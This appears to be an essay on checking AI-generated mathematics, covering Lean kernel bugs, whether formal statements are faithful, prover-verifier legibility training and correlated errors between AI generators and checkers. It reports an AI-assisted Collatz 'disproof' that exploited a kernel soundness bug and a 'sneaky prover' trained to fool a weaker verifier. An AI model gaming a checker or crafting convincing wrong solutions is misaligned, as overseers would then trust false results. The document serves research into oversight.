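### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

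The disproof was invalid, even though the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. A programmer could hide a faulty expression there and make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example. The Lean team had a fix within an hour.

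The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the faulty expression. The nanoda bug had been reported and fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported, but the disproof was checked with an older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the bug report.

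Triggering the bug required sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks definitions first. An ordinary proof would be very unlikely to trigger it by accident, but an AI searching for anything the kernel will accept might.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) draws a more pessimistic lesson. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

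Two days later, de Moura gave a partial answer. An AI specialized in cybersecurity had helped the Lean team find several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These bugs are not quite the case Paulson asked for, because people had gone looking for them, but they do show that the two kernels often fail in different places.

A bug elsewhere in Lean can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean extracts part of a text. The fault made Lean 4.33.1 show the usual signs of success beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ilunga's company had found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

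Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a project with all of them. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of the new kernels checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But Mathlib has only 2.5 million lines, compared with 13 million in the Fermat project and over 50 million in another project. De Moura admits that the current way of using outside kernels does not scale to projects that large.

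### When the paper and the code differ

A sound kernel and a correct statement guarantee that the theorem is true. They don't guarantee that the proof in the paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the original is 1 and this product is −1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factorization instead,

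$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)^2(x+1),$$

and the code compiled. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that Lean had verified the faulty proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's paper was accompanied by a version of the proof in Lean. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs five more, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

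The discrepancy over derivatives looks harmless. The paper's estimate depends on the sum of $1/(1+|k|)^3$ over all pairs of whole numbers $k$, which is finite, so four derivatives are enough. The Lean proof works with the weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code cannot show that the written proof is correct, so it needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Avigad and colleagues write that there is now little doubt about the result itself, even though they find most of the written proof incomprehensible.

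Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result applies only to a method that must work on every possible text. People can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, and GPT-6 Astra identified the missing derivative in less than four minutes after the researchers pointed it to the lemma.

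A more serious dispute concerns Connes' rigidity conjecture. Mathematicians can build a certain algebra from any group, and two different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens when the groups satisfy two conditions, ICC and property (T). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample consisting of two different groups with the same algebra. It came with a 37,000-line Lean proof that both groups satisfy the conditions.

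The next day J. L. Nielsen replied that one of the groups satisfies neither condition. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, lists three possible explanations. The code may define property (T) wrongly, it may prove something about part of the group and apply it to the whole, or the group in the code may not be the one that OpenAI's accompanying document describes.

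If the definition of property (T) is wrong, the disproof fails. If the group in the code only differs from its description, the description needs correcting, but the conjecture is still false because any pair of groups that meets the conditions refutes it. The remaining explanation, that the proof covers only part of the group, is unlikely because a working kernel would not accept such a proof for the whole group.

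Nielsen wrote the objections in Lean too, and that code also compiles. Both sets of code can be valid if they use different definitions or describe different groups. Nielsen writes in the abstract, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that the conjecture "remains open". That conclusion depends on a specific fault in OpenAI's definitions, and none of the three explanations establishes one. Experts could settle the matter by reading the definitions behind the main theorem, which is far less work than tracing 37,000 lines.

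Sometimes the code covers less than the papers. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the same overall shape as a sphere but a different smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on them. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that one such space exists, while the papers also argue that there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers' other results need separate checking.

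### Testing whether a statement is faithful

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal claim it stands for. The kernel can't test this because its input doesn't include the informal claim. AI checkers can help in several ways, and Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem is a convenient test for each.

One way to check the Lean statement is to translate it back into English. A second model, which has not seen the original English, describes what the code means, and a person or a third model compares that description with the original. A good translation would mention that $a$, $b$ and $c$ can be 0. A model might recognize the name "FermatsLastTheorem" and write out the theorem from memory instead of translating the code, so it makes sense to first remove names and comments that identify the theorem.

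Another method is to have two models formalize the same claim separately and then require a Lean proof that their versions are equivalent. No such proof exists if one version allows 0 and the other doesn't, but if neither version accounts for 0, the two will match and both will be wrong.

Proving that two theorems are equivalent does not show that they mean the same thing, because all true statements are equivalent in the sense that Lean uses. Once someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, it is easy to prove that it is equivalent to 2 = 2. Equivalence is a much more informative test for definitions. Two definitions of "prime" are equivalent only if they agree about every number, so a definition that counts 9 as prime is not equivalent to a correct one.

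A checker can also derive consequences from the formal statement and see whether they are true. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that $3^3 + 4^3 \neq 5^3$, which is true because $91 \neq 125$. Buzzard's version implies this too, so that test would not reveal the mistake. But Buzzard's version also implies that $0^3 + 0^3 \neq 0^3$, which is false. The method therefore works best with extreme cases such as 0, 1 and the empty set.

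For the classification of finite simple groups, a checker could test each definition by trying to prove known facts about it. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of that group that gives any other number must be wrong. Passing this test would not prove that the definition is right, since different groups can have the same size.

A checker should also confirm that a theorem's assumptions can hold. If a theorem is about whole numbers greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, because no such numbers exist. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The QbitAI article mentions an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems. The audit produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous theorems, false statements and unreliable axioms, all of which had passed Lean's checks. This shows that unfaithful statements are common even in material that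 researchers use to test AI, although the count does not give an error rate, since one problem can have several findings.

### Formalizing papers that people wrote

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of research papers in mathematics and computer science that AI has translated into Lean. It includes 25,031 papers, 90% of them from 2021 to 2026, according to miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*. The AI also reports where the translation failed. It describes the main results of about 4% of the papers as refuted, and for 75% it notes differences in wording or other minor objections.

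These are not confirmed errors. The AI may have translated a claim wrongly, overlooked a condition or used an old version of the paper. An AI that translated Fermat's Last Theorem as in Buzzard's example could report that the theorem is false and give a valid Lean proof that $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ as evidence. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to verify that the statements are faithful, even though the kernel has checked the proofs.

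The 4% figure is at least plausible, since it lies between the two rates of major errors found in the MathArena search for counterexamples. But that study used different categories, so the agreement is only rough.

Many of the objections are specific enough for an expert to check. One report concerns a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*, which claims that certain averages approach 1, and gives a case in which their real part stays at one-half. The report also proposes a repair, but it raises several other problems for which it has no repair. Another report concerns a 2026 conference paper that adds a rule to a logical system to make it more powerful. The report objects that the new rule already follows from the old ones, so adding it changes nothing.

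At least one author has confirmed an error. Zeilberger (2026) writes that the AI found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. The lemma was true, which is probably why the journal's referees read the proof too quickly. A search for counterexamples would also have missed the error, since a true lemma has none.

Formalization reveals such errors only if the AI reports them. In the polynomial example, GPT-6 Astra replaced a wrong argument with a correct one, and the finished Lean code did not show the original mistake. An AI that formalizes papers to check them therefore needs to record every place where it had to depart from the text. Those records are often more useful to the author than the Lean proof.

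### Proving that software is correct

The same approach works for programs. A programmer writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do, and an AI tries to prove that the program always does it. Unlike a property-based test, a proof covers every possible input.

The statement to be proved here is the specification, and like the rule in a property-based test, it can be wrong or too weak. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

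Under close human supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, one of Lean's new kernels, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory. So if set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche can't accept a contradiction like the one behind the Collatz "disproof".

The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler that turns it into a working program or the other software it needs to run. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a separate compiler, and to produce a proof that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both versions in the same way for both to accept a false proof. But the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a mistake in that kernel could still matter.

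## Explaining an AI discovery so that people can check it

A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody understands the argument. An explanation lets people check an AI's result by following the argument themselves, which also works for results that nobody can formalize. For this to work, the explanation has to give the argument that the result depends on, in a form its readers can follow and in enough detail that they would notice a mistake.

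A school problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) illustrates why an explanation should include the calculations. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Suppose an AI answers that the father is 75 and explains that it worked out Shawna's age from Aliya's and then the father's age from Shawna's. This explanation is easy to follow and sounds right, but it gives the reader nothing to check. If the AI instead writes that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 15 × 5 = 75, the reader can see that it should have multiplied Aliya's age by 3, which makes the father 45.

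A clear, correct explanation can also hide a mistake in the original argument by replacing that argument with a different one. GPT-6 Astra's Lean version of the faulty polynomial proof did this.

A merely persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept a result whether or not it is correct. Suppose half of an AI's results are correct, and readers accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the results they accept are correct. If a more persuasive style raises both rates to 95%, only half of the accepted results are correct, which is no better than accepting everything. Tests of explanations therefore need to include some wrong results.

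*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an account of how a model reached its answer from a solution that people can verify. A valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, however the model found it. But when a medical diagnosis rests on the model's judgment, a doctor might also need to know what influenced that judgment.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

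Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on this model's solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

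The researchers then tried a prover–verifier game, in which a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) judges them. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Each round of the game went as follows.

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
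2. The prover trains on other problems, with instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The sneaky prover earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

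The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. On the problem about Shawna's father, it wrote in the first round that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was all correct, but it reached the wrong answer, 75, by misreading the question.

Over the training rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the model's were before this training, and more of them were correct. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final scores as 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model.

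Training the prover against a small model helped people, which is encouraging because nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. People also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that similar mistakes fool small models and people. However, that result came from a pilot study with design flaws. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, its accuracy often fell below 20%, and people did not clearly get better at judging its solutions.

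The experiment used one set of easy problems with known answers. Given more than 45 seconds, most adults could check a solution by solving the problem themselves. People most need good explanations for problems they can't solve, but developers may have no known answers to those problems to train on.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for its readers. Kim and Lee tested this idea with small, older models. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after a "translator" rewrote its solutions. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right, although it might have done better if it had been able to reason before writing its solution.

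Keeping the solver's answers includes keeping the wrong ones, which were 43% of the total. Making those more convincing would do harm, so Kim and Lee penalized translations during training if they made a wrong answer look especially convincing. The method almost eliminates the loss of accuracy, but we don't yet know whether it makes solutions easier for people to check, because Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

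### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a way to extract ideas from its network that go beyond what chess players already know. After studying positions that illustrated these ideas, all four of the top grandmasters who took part got better at solving new ones.

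Asking players to solve new positions tests an explanation better than asking them whether it was convincing, because a player who felt convinced without understanding it would be unlikely to find better moves. With only four players, though, practice or luck could explain some of the improvement.

The test also shows only that the players learned the idea, and people can learn a wrong idea and apply it consistently. In chess, they can check whether the idea is right by playing the moves against strong opponents. For a mathematical proof, a more direct test would be to plant an error in the explanation and see whether readers find it.

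### Rewriting the unit-distance proof

Mathematicians who explain an AI's proof often improve it. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about pairs of points at distance 1, Alon and colleagues wrote a shorter version of the proof that a reader with a graduate course in algebraic number theory can follow.

Their version treats points in the plane as complex numbers. Adding a complex number of size 1 to a point moves it a distance of 1, so a set with many pairs of points that differ by such numbers has many pairs at distance 1. One lemma turns a high-dimensional grid with enough of these numbers into a set of points in the plane, and another proves that suitable grids exist. A reader can check each lemma separately.

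The model had obtained its numbers of size 1 by using many primes together, which required a delicate balance between several quantities. Will Sawin noticed that one prime was enough if the proof used high powers of it. The new version uses the prime 101, and a reader can confirm by hand that 101 is suitable. One condition, for example, is that some perfect square leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101, and

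$$45^2 = 2{,}025 = 20 \times 101 + 5.$$

The simpler argument gives a weaker bound. Its explicit version guarantees at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs with $\delta$ of only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, while Sawin obtained 0.014 with a more careful argument. But any positive $\delta$ disproves the conjecture, so the simpler argument is better for checking that the conjecture is false.

The rewriting also connected the proof to earlier work. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that closely related ideas were already in the literature and that the AI's paper did not cite them properly. A proof checker would accept the argument with or without the citations. Sawin also tried to extend the method to two related problems, including the three-dimensional version, and found serious obstacles in both. Other mathematicians can learn more from these attempts about where the method might be useful than they could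 from the theorem alone.

The new version explains the theorem better than it explains the model's reasoning. The mathematicians had a record of that reasoning, and Arul Shankar noticed that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. But they could not tell why the model used a slightly more awkward construction than it needed, though one line of the record mentioned possible "nuisances" with the simpler one.

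Because the two arguments differ, checking the new one confirms the theorem but not every step of the original. Thomas Bloom writes that the original was also completely valid. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof that takes 14,831 lines and still assumes two earlier results. The Lean version is much harder to read, but a computer has checked every step it includes.

Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, calls this kind of rewriting "humanization" and thinks it deserves credit as mathematics. Someone who turns fifty pages of AI output into five that others can understand and reuse has made an intellectual contribution even if the theorem stays the same.

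### The human audit of ten proofs

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with written proofs and Lean code for the main theorems. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of the ten chapters. No claim in these assessments of a substantive error in a main result has been confirmed on further checking.

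One apparent error did not survive. The chapter on quantum parallel repetition studies players who play $n$ copies of a game at once. If $W_i$ means that they win copy $i$, and $W_D$ means that they win every copy in a group $D$, one lemma uses the condition

$$\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D} P(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D) > \delta.$$

The bar over $W_i$ means "not", so the condition concerns the average chance of losing one of the remaining copies. An early audit of this chapter by Sienicki and Sienicki reported that the condition was reversed. But the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so they examined a formula about winning. Their objection was reasonable for that formula, which may even have a counterexample, but OpenAI's manuscript was correct on this point. They withdrew the objection in a revision dated August 25.

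Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker had raised false alarms for the same reason, so people can have this problem too. An auditor who objects to a sign or symbol should check the original page before reporting an error.

The audit's favorable result is weaker evidence than a complete check of all ten proofs. Three chapters had only one assessment each, and some reviewers checked the structure of an argument without rederiving every estimate. For the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, one reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error, but the written proof is still only partly checked. Sienicki and Sienicki also contributed to the assessments they summarize, and they used AI to help prepare the article.

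Later research adds some independent evidence. Song proved a stronger version of one of the results about computational difficulty, which implies OpenAI's version if both use the same definitions. Two other papers reused the construction from the chapter on non-sofic groups.

Zhou, working separately with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, presented a proof that a pair of groups refutes Connes' rigidity conjecture. If the proof is right, the conjecture is false even if Nielsen's objections to OpenAI's own counterexample are correct. Zhou's result does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim that there is an infinite family of such groups.

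### Whether a proof needs readers

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticizing, generalizing and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They hold that an unreadable machine-made argument does not function as a proof, even if Lean accepts it.

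Their strongest argument is that a computer can check a proof about a given definition but can't decide whether people chose the right definition. According to Euler's formula, for example, the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces satisfy $V - E + F = 2$. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and debate to work out which solids the formula covers.

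DeMillo and Lipton also argue that a Lean check merely hides the need for trust, because people still have to trust the kernel, the compiler and the AI that wrote the proof. The Collatz "disproof" supports their point about software, but nobody has to trust the AI. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed the check, so they go too far when they predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems.

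In their view, even a perfect check gives people only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They challenge AI companies to pick one theorem and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where the speaker would have to defend the definitions and answer the audience's questions. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, similarly argues that a proof contributes to its field only when other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work, and that automatic checks can't replace human referees.

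The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is the hardest case for DeMillo and Lipton's argument. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude, and said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Dozens of people reran the Lean check. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof a day later, before anyone had written out a full proof for people to read.

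The check was convincing partly because Mathlib's experts had settled the formal statement years earlier. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign one. If that value had been 0, an early version of the statement would have been false for a trivial reason. Mathematicians noticed this, showed that the value was about −0.98, and later excluded the point from the statement. This supports DeMillo and Lipton's point about definitions, but it also shows that people can agree on a definition without reading the proof.

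Fukui separates five jobs that journals ask referees to do, and a kernel does only some of them.

| Question for a referee | What a kernel can settle |
|---|---|
| Does the argument have gaps? | Whether the formal proof has any |
| Does it prove what the author claims? | Only part of this, since people must judge the formal statement |
| Is the result important? | Nothing |
| Can other mathematicians understand and use it? | Nothing |
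| Who deserves the credit? | Nothing |

Formalizing a proof can also show its author where an explanation is missing. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a 60-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee doubted it and suggested formalizing it in Lean. While doing so, Fukui discovered that the proof confused the claim that an expression is not the square of a polynomial with the claim that it never equals a square number. For example, $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of a polynomial, but at $t = 0$ it equals 1, which is a square number. The proof needed a further claim that the manuscript had not proved.

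Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a Lean check without studying the proof is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman does believe such checks, but thinks mathematicians should not claim to know a result until the argument has personally convinced them. A verdict alone doesn't explain why a result is true. In one of Friedman's examples, you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, and failing helps you see why two is the limit.

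Friedman is right that most people who cite a Lean check will never run it. But mathematicians also rely on authority when they use published theorems, and that authority can be weaker than a Lean check. Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in one of his important papers had been wrong for years. Fukui attributes the error's survival to readers not checking difficult arguments by authors they trust. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean check, and its result doesn't depend on the author's reputation.

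In *Discussion* (2025), an online exchange that Kevin Buzzard started, Timothy Chow argued that a proof's origin doesn't matter once people have properly vetted it. Emily Riehl wanted a higher standard for AI-written proofs, including formal verification. She argued that gaps in human proofs are often easy to fill, and that the theorem is often true even when the written proof has a mistake, but that nobody should assume the same of fluent text from an AI.

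The two sides are partly answering different questions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) suggests that a certificate settles whether a statement is true, while mathematicians decide whether it has become part of mathematics. The defenders of machine checking are right that a certificate can settle truth, provided that the formal statement and the software are sound. But a verdict alone does not teach anyone a method they can use on another problem, as DeMillo and Lipton point out.

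Fukui calls the gap between checking a result and understanding it an "understanding debt". People started to reduce this debt for the Riemann hypothesis within days. A rewrite cut the Lean code to 112,827 lines. A 265-page guide for human readers derives the central inequality from 13 assumptions that it does not prove. Three mathematicians have also proposed a public collaboration whose goals include a proof that people can read.

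## Errors that the checker shares with the system it checks

A second opinion helps when the second person catches what the first one missed, so the two must make mistakes in different cases. Two doctors who learned the same outdated rule will recommend the same wrong treatment, and their agreement will reassure the patient. AI models learn from much of the same text, so a generator and its checker can have this problem too. The earlier calculation of how much to trust a pass used the checker's recall on errors in general, but the relevant figure is its recall on the errors this particular generator makes, which can be much lower.

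### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for the event that two models both accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as they coincide more often. Then

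$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose the generator accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is

$$0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.3\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025,$$

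or about 2.5%, five times as many. It can't exceed 5%, because the checker accepts only 5% of false claims in total.

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Checker's recall on the generator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 50% |

In every row, the checker rejects 95% of all false claims. A developer who measured its recall on a general collection of mistakes would get 95%, even if the checker caught only half of the generator's mistakes.

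### Measuring false agreement

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families separately judge the same five sets of claims. They recorded the models' answers and trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes". On a fourth dataset of simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, the figure was below 3%. Half of the claims in these tests were false, so these shares would probably be lower for a generator that is usually right.

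Many developers choose a checker from a different company, hoping to avoid shared errors. In this study, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

The formula explains why the benefit was so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but having each model accept only 17% of false claims reduces it to 8.0%. A modest gain in accuracy therefore reduces false agreement about as much as changing families does. False agreement also varied far more across individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than across family averages.

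These models judged fixed claims rather than each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's output, so the problem could be worse in practice.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires ground truth, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without any. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask the models about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error, whichever claim is false.

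Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the check detects a shared error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, and the check misses the error because two correct models would also accept one claim and reject the other.

After the correction for answering "yes", the check detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreements between models' answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The check works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most like to use. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can detect the rest from the verdicts without some assumption about which claims are true. The check's count is therefore a minimum, and a count of zero does not mean the models share no errors.

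Someone also has to make sure that exactly one claim in each pair is true. "Some swans are white" and "Some swans are not white" are both true, even though they look like opposites. If two models accepted both claims, the check would wrongly count them as sharing an error.

### Similar mistakes across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

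Some of this agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which people might choose too. The shared errors are just as much of a problem for checking, because a checker that reaches the same wrong answer as the generator will accept it, whereas one that reaches a different wrong answer will reject the generator's.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

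Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

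Models also give similar answers to questions that have no answer key. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and got similar ideas from all of them. A checker that would have proposed the same hypothesis as the generator may be less likely to question it.

A forecasting study found an even higher correlation, though the result needs careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

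Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. By this definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be off by 0.5 in the same direction each time. Some correlation is therefore built into the measure, so the 0.77 can't be used as $\rho$ in the formula for false agreement. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common bias.

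### Nine judges with about two votes

If errors were independent, a majority vote among several decent checkers would be very reliable. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

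The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$\frac{9}{1 + (9-1)\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Five judges already provide almost 2.0 votes' worth of information. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number would provide less than 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and it beat the panel on two other sets of sentences. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

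More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, for example, raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Choosing judges from different companies did not guarantee independence, since the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

Some of these errors are debatable because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test with fixed correct answers. By the same measure, ten people were worth four to six votes on the sentence tasks, though this comparison somewhat favors people because their own majority decided which answers were right.

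### Judges that favor familiar answers

Earlier experiments that Goel and colleagues cite found that models rate their own outputs too highly. A common precaution is to have a different model judge them. To test whether this precaution is enough, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key.

Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

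This can happen even when the judge has no preference for familiar text. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often by more when the models came from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that has the wrong answer will mark the right one as wrong.

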